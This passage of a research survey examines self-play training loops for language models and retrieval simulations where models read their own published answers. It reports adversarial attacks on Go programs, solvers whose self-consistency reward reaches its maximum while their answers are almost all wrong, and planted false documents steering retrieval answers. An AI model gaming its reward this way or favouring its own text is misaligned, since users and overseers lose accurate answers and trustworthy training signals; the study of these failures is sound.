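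Amateurs beat both adversaries, even though the adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A program's results against itself can't reveal this cycle. KataGo's training games were all scored correctly under the rules, but two copies with the same blind spot may rarely create the positions that would expose it. RLHF has a similar gap, because annotators can't judge answers that the policy never writes.

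Attempts at repair have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three by training new adversaries against each repaired program. For the first, KataGo's developer had started a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from hand-written positions with ring-shaped groups. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But a new adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, using a variant of the same attack. Another beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, using an entirely different attack.

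For the second repair, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its games against the attacker. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which the ring attack also beat.

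Tseng and colleagues ruled out the network type and name self-play as a likely remaining cause, because playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They argue by elimination, since all three repairs kept self-play as the main form of training. The second repair also suggests that adding opponents isn't enough. The defender learned to beat each new attacker, but then lost to slightly different ring shapes that a human player would handle easily.

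A Nash equilibrium protects a player only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards but their own and exchange a limited number of hints. Two copies of a program could learn to treat a hint about red cards as an instruction to play the oldest card. They would score well together but badly with a person who took the hint literally. In Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances, a strategy that works among copies of one program could also fail with people who expect something else from an ally. The rules of these games also produce correct scores, but they don't determine what a hint or an offer of support means.

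### How a model sets its own exercises

Most of the language experiments below build on two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. In Absolute Zero, a single model acts as both proposer and solver (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025). In the simplest kind of task, the proposer writes a short program and an input. The system runs the program, checks that the task is valid and stores the output as the reference answer. The solver then tries to predict that output. It gets a reward for a correct prediction, and the proposer gets a larger reward for tasks that are hard for the solver. This is a corrected loop, because the reference answer comes from running the program.

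R-Zero uses mathematics questions in ordinary language, for which no program supplies the answer. Two copies of the same base model take the two roles, and the solver's own majority answer serves as the reference. In the formula that Li, He and colleagues give in *R-Diverse* (2026), the proposer's reward for a question q is

$$R(q) = \min(s,\,1-s) - \lambda P$$

Here, s is the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer, P is a penalty for repeating other questions in the same batch, and λ is the penalty's weight. Before the penalty, the proposer's reward is 0.5 if five of ten attempts agree and 0.1 if nine do. The system keeps questions with a middling s, and the solver trains on them, with the majority vote taken as the correct answer. The loop is closed because everything in it except the base model and the prompts comes from the two copies.

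The proposer's reward favours questions at the edge of the solver's ability, but the solver's answers can also split for other reasons, such as ambiguity in the question. Suppose the proposer asks how many handshakes there are when six couples meet, without saying whether partners shake hands with each other. If half the attempts answer 66 and half answer 60, the proposer earns the maximum reward of 0.5, and the solver then trains on whichever reading happens to win the vote.

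Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, suggest that language self-play differs from games mainly because a proposer can learn question templates that reliably make the solver give inconsistent answers, without learning what makes a question hard. In a game, a position that challenges a good opponent generally has to be strategically demanding.

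However, computed reference answers don't guarantee better test results. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 46.4%, while R-Zero raised it to 49.1%. Absolute Zero trains on code, so these tests also measure how well its training carries over to mathematics.

### The data-gate experiment

A system that can run programs can use the results to decide which tasks enter the training pool, to score answers, or both. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these uses in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both self-play roles for up to 700 steps on each of two tasks.

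In the coding task, the solver predicts what a Python function will print. The second task, a controlled twin of the first, uses a made-up language that is new to the model and has 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression has exactly one integer value. With the data gate on, a Python program enters the pool only if it runs successfully and gives the same output on two runs. On the twin task, an expression enters only if it gives a value for every input in a small test grid. With the gate off, anything the system can parse enters.

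The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on agreement among its 16 attempts (the self-consistency reward). The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's pass rate over eight further attempts, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

| Data gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Coding accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
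|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

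The third gated run was the most surprising, because it came within four points of the run that used true outputs for everything. In this half-open loop, the Python interpreter only accepted or rejected tasks, and neither role's reward used the true output.

Without the gate, every coding run fell below 1%, but in two different ways. Solvers with the self-consistency reward converged on wrong answers that agreed with each other. Pu and colleagues found that the gap between that reward and the solver's true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver received nearly the full reward while getting almost no answers right.

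For solvers scored against the true output, the problem was that the task pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, so the reward stopped carrying useful information. A program that prints Python's hash of a word, for example, normally gives a different number each time Python starts, so no solver can predict it. This would explain why the solver stopped learning, but not why it lost an ability it had at the start, with accuracy falling from 0.14 to 0.002. Pu and colleagues don't trace how that happened.

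The twin task can't produce changing outputs. Without a gate, solvers scored against the truth stayed near their starting accuracy on it, but self-consistency solvers still collapsed. One likely reason is that ungated expressions can fail, for instance by dividing by zero, which leaves the task with no right answer. A solver scored against the truth then earns nothing on every attempt, so the task has no effect on its training. A self-consistency solver can still earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time.

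Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the gate and not on the reward. The coding results support this, but on the twin task the choice of reward determined whether runs held steady or collapsed. They explain this exception by arguing that the twin task's interpreter acts as an implicit gate. The gated runs' gains on the twin task were also modest, at 7 to 10 points on a 150-question test with a standard error of about 4 points.

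A gated self-consistency loop that hasn't collapsed after 700 steps could still fail later. The most stable majority-vote run described earlier, which used problems from an existing dataset, didn't collapse until about 1,000 steps, although the steps in the two experiments aren't the same size.

### Why a proposer with the right answers made things worse

Both ungated coding runs with a self-consistency solver collapsed, but the one whose proposer was rewarded using true outputs collapsed in fewer steps than the one with no access to them. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that this proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts most easily come to agree.

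The reward formulas suggest another possible cause. Suppose a program prints 7 and the solver answers 0 every time. The solver earns the full self-consistency reward. Its pass rate against the true output is zero, so the proposer also earns its full reward. Both roles therefore get the highest possible reward when the solver is consistently wrong. If the pass rate is instead measured against the proposer's own claimed output, and the proposer also claims 0, the pass rate is 100% and the proposer earns nothing, so training pushes it towards other tasks. The two roles could easily make the same mistake because they share the same parameters.

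The evidence for the paradox is thin, since it comes from a single pair of coding runs that both ended near zero. On the twin task, the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. With the gate on, the same combination of rewards reached 0.67 on the coding task.

### Loosening the gate

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed fraction of failing programs through the gate, in the setup where neither role's reward uses the true output. At 5%, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the coding test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%.

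A broader average that included easier tests was 0.329 at the 40% setting, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so a developer who watched only this average would have missed the collapse. Comparing the reward with true accuracy on the training tasks would have given a warning at 5%.

The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on how many proposals fail as well as on the fraction of failures the gate admits. If half of all proposals fail and the gate admits 40% of those, bad tasks make up 29% of the new entries. If 90% of proposals fail, bad tasks make up 78%. Bad tasks also affect what the proposer writes next. Pu and colleagues cite a theorem that predicts a model can keep learning from a fixed set of tasks as long as its checker is better than chance. Their gate met that condition at every setting below 100%, and they attribute the earlier collapse to the feedback through the proposer.

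Loosening the gate later didn't help either. After 150 steps with a strict gate, the researchers began admitting 5% of failing programs, and by step 500 accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which a 5% leak from the first step did almost no damage. A late change may be more disruptive, or individual runs may vary a lot.

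The strict gate gave the best results, but learning still slowed after about 160 steps and stopped at around step 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Admitting up to 20% of failing programs didn't increase that share, so the gate wasn't the main bottleneck. Pu and colleagues attribute the limit to the proposer's capacity to write new problems of suitable difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

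### How the tasks become repetitive

Chae and colleagues used the model's entropy to measure narrowing in Absolute Zero. Entropy is high when many next tokens are about equally likely and low when one dominates. It fell during training in both the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. In the smaller model, entropy stayed higher when the researchers froze the proposer role, probably because updates from both roles otherwise put more pressure on the same parameters. Freezing the proposer only slows the narrowing because it adds no outside information.

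The exercises can still be useful when entropy falls. The proposer's questions kept getting harder during training, and the solver improved when it had only a few attempts at each test problem. With many attempts, the original model did slightly better than the trained one. For example, suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems, while the trained model has a 90% chance on five and no chance on the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45% on average and the original 10%. With a hundred attempts at each, the original solves nearly all of them and the trained model only half.

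In Chae and colleagues' tests, the disadvantage with many attempts was not statistically significant. They also give a formal argument that self-play can't produce solutions the base model gives zero probability. This rules out little, because language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability. In practice, self-play is limited by how rarely good solutions appear in the samples.

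R-Zero shows a clearer decline. Li and colleagues found that its average mathematics score on Qwen3-4B-Base peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, almost back to its starting score. The 8-billion-parameter version fell less, from 54.7% to 53.1%, and stayed above its starting 49.2%. Over the same rounds, the share of the 4-billion-parameter proposer's new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

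R-Zero penalises repetition, but only by comparing the wording of questions within the same batch. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits is worded differently from one about the wheels of cars and motorbikes, though both need the same two equations. The proposer can also reuse a template from an earlier round without penalty. The penalty therefore kept falling while actual repetition increased.

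### Keeping the tasks varied

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Diverse, discourages both kinds of repetition. A separate code model turns each question into a short program, replacing details such as chickens with variables. The system compares these programs instead of the questions' wording, and penalises new questions that resemble any in a memory of past ones. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training so that the solver doesn't forget earlier skills.

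With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6%. Removing the memory part cut this to 49.6%, and removing the comparison of programs cut it to 50.5%. The code model provides an outside measure of similarity, but the reference answers are still the solver's majority votes. R-Diverse therefore slows the narrowing without correcting errors that the solver makes consistently.

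Dineen and colleagues tested a cruder method, vocabulary dropout. Before each batch, the system randomly blocks 15% or 25% of the tokens the proposer could write, except for a few needed for formatting. The blocked set changes with each batch, so the proposer can't settle on fixed phrases. Random blocking adds no information about mathematics and no outside signal about the answers.

The researchers ran an R-Zero loop for five rounds, using the proposer's stated answer as the reference instead of the majority vote. Without dropout, nearly all the narrowing occurred between the first and second rounds, while the usual measures of word overlap stayed flat. Blocking 25% of tokens with dropout raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average score from 39.4% to 43.8%. The untrained model scored 38.9%, so ordinary self-play had improved it by only 0.5 percentage points.

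If the errors on the six tests are independent, the 4.4-point gain has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The gain is probably real, though it is the best result among several settings. The 4-billion-parameter solver gained one point when the researchers blocked 15% of tokens and lost nearly two points when they blocked 25%.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the final round's questions of suitable difficulty:

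| Model size | Tokens blocked | Questions of suitable difficulty | Proposer's answer correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None | 946 | 275 | 29% |
| 4 billion | 25% | 1,222 | 269 | 22% |
| 8 billion | None | 510 | 163 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 25% | 1,408 | 325 | 23% |

Dropout made the average question less reliable at both model sizes. In the larger model it also doubled the number of questions with correct answers, while in the smaller one it mostly added bad questions. This could explain why the same amount of blocking helped one solver and hurt the other. Correctness also fell over time in every condition, which is a separate problem from the narrowing. The share of correct proposer answers, measured somewhat differently than in the table, fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last.

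Dineen and colleagues then added an outside signal by having GPT-5-mini solve the 8-billion-parameter proposers' final-round questions. They kept only the questions on which it agreed with the proposer. A fresh 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% when trained on the remaining questions written with dropout, and 38.2% when trained on those written without it. So the extra variety was useful in itself, at least after an outside model had removed most of the errors.

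*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) brings in outside information earlier. In its system, PasoDoble, the proposer receives a passage from a large collection of mathematical text before writing each question and its answer. The proposer's reward is higher when the solver does badly, with a small bonus for questions unlike its recent ones, but it is zero if the solver's answer matches the proposer's in 20% of attempts or fewer. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 41.5% on six mathematics tests after initial supervised training, and 51.2% after PasoDoble.

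The passages give the proposer outside information about what to ask, but the proposer still writes the answer key. Apart from the bonus, a question's reward is 1.1 minus the solver's rate of agreement with the key. A question with a wrong key earns 0.8 if the solver makes the same mistake in 30% of its attempts, while a sound question that the solver gets right 80% of the time earns 0.3. The 20% threshold therefore removes only errors that the solver rarely shares. The passages also didn't help the smallest models, with about half a billion parameters.

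A smaller experiment also suggests that outside text widens the range of tasks. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write 1,000 queries each without examples. The most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, contained the equivalent of 12 and 11 distinct kinds of query. The best method of prompting with examples from a fixed set of 175 produced the equivalent of 29. The researchers didn't train on these queries, so the experiment doesn't show how long the extra variety would last in a loop.

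### When no program can check the answer

Yu and colleagues also surveyed the field and found that self-play research concentrated on subjects such as mathematics and code, where a program can check answers. Other subjects, such as creative writing, have received far less attention.

Tool use falls in between. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the tool call that should satisfy the request. To keep the tasks varied, the system draws each one's subject and number of tools from a distribution the developer sets, which is a simple outside signal about coverage. A program can check that the tool exists and that its required settings are present, but not whether the call does what the user wanted, so the solver itself rates how well the call matches the request, from 1 to 5. A misunderstanding shared by the proposer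 and solver could pass all of these checks.

For essays or stories, even the partial checks are missing, and developers usually use a model as the judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine such judges on 150 comparisons, chosen because length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without further guidance and from 64% to 84% with an explicit list of criteria, compared with 50% for guessing. Because of how the comparisons were chosen, these figures don't measure ordinary error rates, but a proposer and solver that train against a judge would tend to find examples of this kind.

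The criteria count as an outside signal if people write them, but much less so if the model does. Neither this test nor the training experiments above show whether such a list would keep a self-play loop stable over many rounds of writing. The remedies for repetition might not work for writing either. R-Diverse depends on turning each task into a program, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work for subjects that are hard to formalise.

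The data gate would be even harder to replace. A developer could run the judge twice on each task and discard tasks where its verdicts differ, much as Pu and colleagues ran each program twice. But a judge that always prefers the longer story would give the same verdict both times, so this check would not catch the bias.

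## Simulations of retrieval from documents the model wrote

Self-play changes a model's parameters, but a model can also read its own earlier text while its parameters stay fixed. In the bridge example, the model found its own published guess through a web search.

One new page among many need not change much. Whether the loop amplifies the answer depends on two selections. The retriever ranks the pages and passes the top few to the model, which then relies on some of them more than others. Suppose self-authored documents make up a share m of the relevant pages and receive a share c of the model's citations. Then

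$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{m}{1-m}\times\rho\times\kappa$$

where ρ is the factor by which the ranking favours self-authored pages and κ is the factor by which the model favours them when citing. If both factors are 1, the pages get exactly their share. If both are 2, pages that make up 10% of the pool get 31% of the citations. When people publish answers based on those citations, m rises for the next round.

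### Ten rounds of adding answers to an index

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early simulation of the whole loop in *Spiral of Silence*. They started with a collection of human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four factual question sets. Five language models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and a version of Llama 2, each wrote a 100-word background document on every question from memory, and the researchers added these to the index. In each later round, the system retrieved five documents per question, the models used them to write new background documents, and the researchers added those to the index too. They ran ten rounds, adding 4,000 documents in each.

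Adding five machine-written documents per question to the index changed the ranking immediately. BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, gave these documents 20% to 58% of the top five places, depending on the question set. BGE, which compares embeddings, gave them 81% to 86%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a bias in the retriever or the real relevance of the documents. Each machine-written document addressed one exact question, whereas a human-written passage may mention the answer only in passing.

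After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on all four question sets. This is less striking than it sounds, because by then the index contained about 50 machine-written documents on each question, enough to fill all 50 places.

A search counted as successful if any of the top five documents contained the correct answer. Adding the first batch of machine text usually raised the success rate. For example, BM25's rose from 62.5% to 82% on the TriviaQA question set. Over the remaining rounds, the success rate fell by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA, but the models' answers stayed about as accurate as before.

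Both can be true. Suppose the models answer six questions out of ten correctly, while the top human-written documents contain the answers to eight. Once the models' documents fill the top five places, the search finds correct text for only six questions. The search has become worse, but the models still get six right. Chen and colleagues found that by round ten, the retrieved documents almost always contained the correct answer when the model answered correctly, and almost never did when it answered incorrectly. Fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. The loop had kept the existing errors while pushing down the documents that could have corrected them, and a developer who measured only answer accuracy would not have noticed.

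In a separate run with BM25, the researchers replaced the small early models with larger, better ones as the rounds went on, but this didn't reverse the trend. Answer accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, while the human-written share of the top five fell from 77.7% to 5.8%.

Other simulations started the loop with false documents, each written to support a particular wrong answer. The models repeated those answers much more often, and on two question sets the planted answers outnumbered the correct ones. The number of wrong answers fell slightly over the rounds, perhaps because the models could answer some questions correctly without the documents or because some accurate human text was still in the early results. BM25 was the least affected of the four retrieval methods tested.

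Two filters slowed the loop without stopping it. One used a detector to remove machine-written documents from the top results. On Natural Questions, more than 30% of the top five documents were still human-written after ten rounds with this filter, but answer accuracy fell on every question set, by over 14% on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues suspect that the detector also removed useful human text. The other filter replaced documents that were too similar to the rest of the top five. It maintained or improved answer accuracy but kept little human text in the results.

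### Ranking and citation measured separately

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) measured the two selections separately. For each of 1,000 search questions, they collected ten web pages through Google and had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write 20 articles based on random combinations of those pages. They added one article per question to the collected pages in each of 20 rounds. After each round, a ranker chose the top ten documents, and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them, citing its sources.

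The answers never entered the pool, so the simulation covers only part of a loop. It shows how ranking and citation behave when the amount of machine text grows at a fixed rate.

| Ranker | Round | Machine text in pool | In top ten | In citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 5 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 10 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
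| BM25 | 20 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| Language model | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Language model | 5 | 33% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| Language model | 10 | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| Language model | 20 | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

In round ten, the figures imply that BM25's ranking roughly doubled the odds of machine text (ρ = 2.1) and that citation raised them by about a further 60% (κ = 1.6). When a language model did the ranking, ρ was 3.2 and κ only 1.2. The round-five figures understate the preference for machine text, because there were only five machine-written articles to fill ten places, which capped their share at 50%. BM25 still put more than four of the five in the top ten.

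Some of this success may have been deserved, as a stronger model judged 67% of the articles factually correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. The researchers also designed the articles to rank well by telling GPT-5-nano to act as a specialist in search-engine optimisation and include rare keywords from the original pages. BM25 gives extra weight to rare words, so it would have ranked these articles higher whoever wrote them.

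A second experiment used misleading articles, in which GPT-5-nano had replaced names and numbers with plausible errors. Here ranking reduced the share of machine text. When these articles made up two-thirds of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places with BM25 and less than 0.1% with the language-model ranker. Even with BM25, they received only 0.5% of the citations.

Yu and colleagues describe the two experiments as successive stages, in which good machine text first dominates the results and low-quality or malicious text then enters them. But both experiments started from the same clean pool, so they don't show that the first stage leads to the second.

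### Whether retrievers prefer machine-written text

In the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, machine text could differ from human text in substance as well as style. A fairer test of the ranking step is to have a language model rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, then check which version ranks higher. Researchers using this method had reported that neural retrievers, which rank text with a trained network, tend to rank the machine version higher, an effect they call source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes this bias to the retrievers overrating predictable, low-perplexity text.

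Two newer studies find that the preference depends on how the retriever was trained. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, point out that earlier tests used retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that annotators marked as relevant. They reproduced the original finding with four such retrievers, then tested versions that had not yet been trained on any relevance labels. One of these, Contriever, preferred human text. On scientific claims, its score for ranking a relevant passage first was 27.7 for human passages and 22.7 for machine rewrites. After MS MARCO training, the scores were 24.0 and 31.0.

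*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured LLM-generated text on every dataset, and 61 of these 70 results were statistically significant. The other eight retrievers had mixed preferences, and one, BCE, strongly favoured human text on most datasets.

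They then trained three of the other retrievers on MS MARCO. The retrievers favoured machine text in 16 of 42 combinations of retriever and dataset before this training, and in 38 afterwards. In eight combinations, training weakened an existing preference for machine text, although Huang and colleagues describe the shift towards it as consistent. Xion and Nejdl saw the same weakening with another retriever, E5, on scientific claims. Training on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers towards a mild preference for machine text, whether they started with a stronger preference for it or none.

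Huang and colleagues suggest that retrievers favour machine text because of their training data. Passages that annotators marked relevant tend to have lower perplexity and more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection, and machine rewrites differ from their human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to use these features as a shortcut for judging relevance will therefore also favour machine text.

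But perplexity can't explain much by itself. In Huang and colleagues' data, its correlation with retrieval scores was between −0.02 and −0.03, which accounts for at most 0.1% of the variation. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity using the retriever's own network and found that it agreed with relevance hardly better than chance. The shortcut, if it exists, probably depends on features that neither measure captures.

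For the loop, the size of the preference matters as much as its cause. When half the pool was machine-written, Huang and colleagues' five label-trained retrievers gave machine text 51% to 56% of the top five places on MS MARCO itself, weighted by rank, which is a ρ of at most 1.3. The strongest preference on any dataset was 67%, or a ρ of 2. Style alone therefore seems too weak to explain why BGE gave machine text more than 80% of the top places in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The machine text there probably gained more from answering the exact question.

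The preference could also grow. Xion and Nejdl found that training a retriever on machine-written passages gives it a pronounced preference for them. If a search company trained its next retriever on results that were already mostly machine-written, ρ might increase from one version to the next. The simulations here don't include retraining the retriever.

### One question about Twitch streamers

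*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports the largest simulations of the full loop. The simulations measure how much a model's answers to the same question vary, rather than whether they are correct.

Their main example is the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 six web pages, including Wikipedia's list of the most-followed channels, and asked it the question ten times. All ten answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc, and two named Squeezie.

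In each round, the researchers then had the model expand one of its answers into an online article, replaced one of the six pages with it, and asked the question ten more times. By round five, each streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. All ten still named Kai Cenat and the other streamers who had been in every original answer. They now also named xQc, but none named Ninja, who had been in many of the original answers.

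Chance plays a large part in which streamers the model keeps naming. If half the answers name xQc and one randomly chosen answer becomes an article, xQc has an even chance of being in it. Once the article is among the sources, the model reads it before writing each of the next ten answers, so those answers are more likely to agree with it and with each other. Nine separate runs on this question ended with different sets of streamers, as one would expect from drift.

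Across all the questions, names that appeared in few of the ten original answers were the most likely to disappear. But even names that appeared in all ten disappeared about 7–10% of the time. Copying alone can't remove a name that every answer contains, but ten answers are a small sample. A name with a 95% chance of appearing in any one answer will appear in all ten 60% of the time.

### Three simulations of the loop

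Druck and Smith divided their 1,019 questions into two types. Entity questions ask for a list or comparison of named things, such as streamers or restaurants. Editorial questions ask for advice, such as how to improve a personal brand. The starting sources for each question were pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it in January 2026.

In every round, the model wrote ten answers using the same sources, and a model then turned one or more of them into articles without changing the substance. What happened to the articles depended on the simulation:

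- In Replace All, ten rounds long, articles based on the latest answers replaced every source after each round.
- In Replace One, 20 rounds long, a single article replaced one of the original sources in each round, so none were left by round ten.
- In Search, 30 rounds long, each new article joined a pool that also kept the original pages, and a search tool chose the ten most relevant passages from the pool.

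Search is the most realistic of the three because an article the model wrote had to compete with the original pages before the model could read it.

Collapse meant that all ten answers in a round named exactly the same things, for entity questions, or that GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other, for editorial questions. By these criteria, 1,216 of the 1,528 runs (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% already met the criterion in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles.

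| Simulation | Model | Entity questions collapsed, first round | Last round | Editorial questions collapsed, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% | 11% | 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |
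| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 74% | 8% | 83% |

The rates are high for models from three companies, though Gemini and Claude started from different sources than the OpenAI models did. In a control without self-authored articles, the answers varied from round to round only as much as random sampling would produce and didn't collapse, so repeating the question was not enough to cause the effect.

Collapse also began early. By the second round of Replace One, when the model had read just one self-authored article (10–20% of its sources), 23 of the 101 entity questions had collapsed (22.8%). In Replace All, where every source was self-authored, 29 had collapsed (28.7%). The difference between the two could easily be chance, but the rise from three questions at the start is much too large to be chance.

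One article can have nearly as much effect as replacing all the sources. The articles in Replace All came from different answers, so they still conflicted with one another. In Replace One, the model read the same article for all ten new answers, and that article contained a complete list it could follow.

In the Search runs on entity questions, collapse was less common when the original answers were long or named many different things. These correlations were modest, at −0.25 and −0.34, so most of the variation in collapse between questions has some other cause.

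Druck and Smith ran 68 preliminary experiments and generally chose settings that slowed collapse. For example, they asked for longer answers because short ones led to quick collapse. They also used articles instead of the model's raw answers, which caused faster collapse, because articles looked more like the original sources. They did not test instructions designed to keep the answers varied.

Collapse in this sense can happen without any answer being wrong. "Who are the best Twitch streamers?" has no single correct answer, and a person who asks once may get a good list. The loss is that many people now get the same list, where they would once have got different ones, and the streamers on it owe their places partly to chance.

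### Why the model cites its own articles

Druck and Smith looked for the cause by comparing citation rates in the second round of Replace One. The rate was 38.9% for self-authored articles, 7.4% for original pages that a detector classed as human-written, and 9.4% for original pages it classed as machine-written. Machine authorship in general therefore seems to make little difference to citation.

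To check whether the self-authored articles were simply better sources, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, accuracy and organisation. The self-authored articles scored higher on most qualities and tied with the other sources on accuracy. The largest gap, 1.23 points, was for answering the question directly.

Among sources with perfect scores for directness, organisation and relevance, the self-authored articles still had a citation rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for the others. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, the estimated effect of self-authorship was 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 23 to 29.

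Druck and Smith suggest that the model is biased towards its own text, similar to the self-preference found in model judges. Their evidence shows that the quality scores don't explain the whole gap, but it doesn't establish that bias explains the rest. Each self-authored article combined what the model had found most useful in the original pages for that exact question, and someone writing an answer could reasonably cite one page that covers every point instead of six that each cover a few. A five-point score for directness may be too crude to capture that advantage. In Druck and Smith's tests of the Search simulation, splitting documents into smaller passages made collapse less common, which is consistent with this alternative explanation.

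Yu and colleagues' results also point in this direction. GPT-5-nano wrote both the articles and the answers in their experiment, but none of the articles expanded an earlier answer. The model favoured these articles in its citations by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the ranker and the round. In Druck and Smith's data, the citation rate for self-authored articles was four to five times the rate for original pages, and nearly three times when only pages with perfect scores were compared. The models and instructions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that whether an article contains the model's own answer may matter more than whether the model wrote it.

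Druck and Smith propose two further experiments that could separate these explanations. One would add an article that gives a different answer, and the other would have one model read articles by another. If a model favoured another company's well-organised summary as strongly as its own, "self-preference" would be the wrong name for the effect. The loop would still occur, but it would include text from every model that writes such summaries.

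### How far the simulations apply to the web

*RAG Collapse* is a preprint from Graphite Growth, a marketing firm whose own prompt-tracking tool supplied some of the questions. The researchers have published their raw data, but marketers have a commercial interest in which names appear in AI answers, so an independent replication would still be useful.

The most important omission is new human writing, which Druck and Smith left out because it would have added many more settings to choose. If a pool in the Search simulation starts with ten original pages, by the last round it also contains 29 self-authored articles, which make up 74% of the total. If a person had published one page on the subject for every article, the self-authored share would have been 43%, and some of the new pages would have named streamers the model had forgotten. The final collapse rates are therefore probably too high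 for subjects that people still write about often. The omission matters less for the second-round result, because that result needs only one article.

Druck and Smith also ran most questions only once in each simulation, because a run often cost $5 or more. Single runs are enough to estimate how often collapse occurs across questions, but not how likely it is for any particular question.

Replace All and Replace One also assume that the search engine always finds the new articles. In reality, an article about streamers competes with thousands of other pages, and the search engine may never show it. The Search simulation only partly removes this assumption, because its pool starts with just a few pages. It also gives the new articles a ranking advantage, since the search tool retrieved them more often than their share of the pool would predict. Druck and Smith suggest this is because the articles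 are so similar to the question.

### When the answer changes only the query

A model's answer can also change which documents a later search finds without being added to the collection. In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023) combine the question with the model's first answer and use both to search Wikipedia again. The model then writes a second answer from the new results, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

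One question asks for the height of the player who won an Australian football award in 2015. The first search finds the winner, Jesse Hogan, but not his height, and the model says he is 198 cm tall. The second search includes this wrong answer. Because the answer contains Hogan's name, the search finds the page about him, which gives his height as 195 cm, and the model corrects itself.

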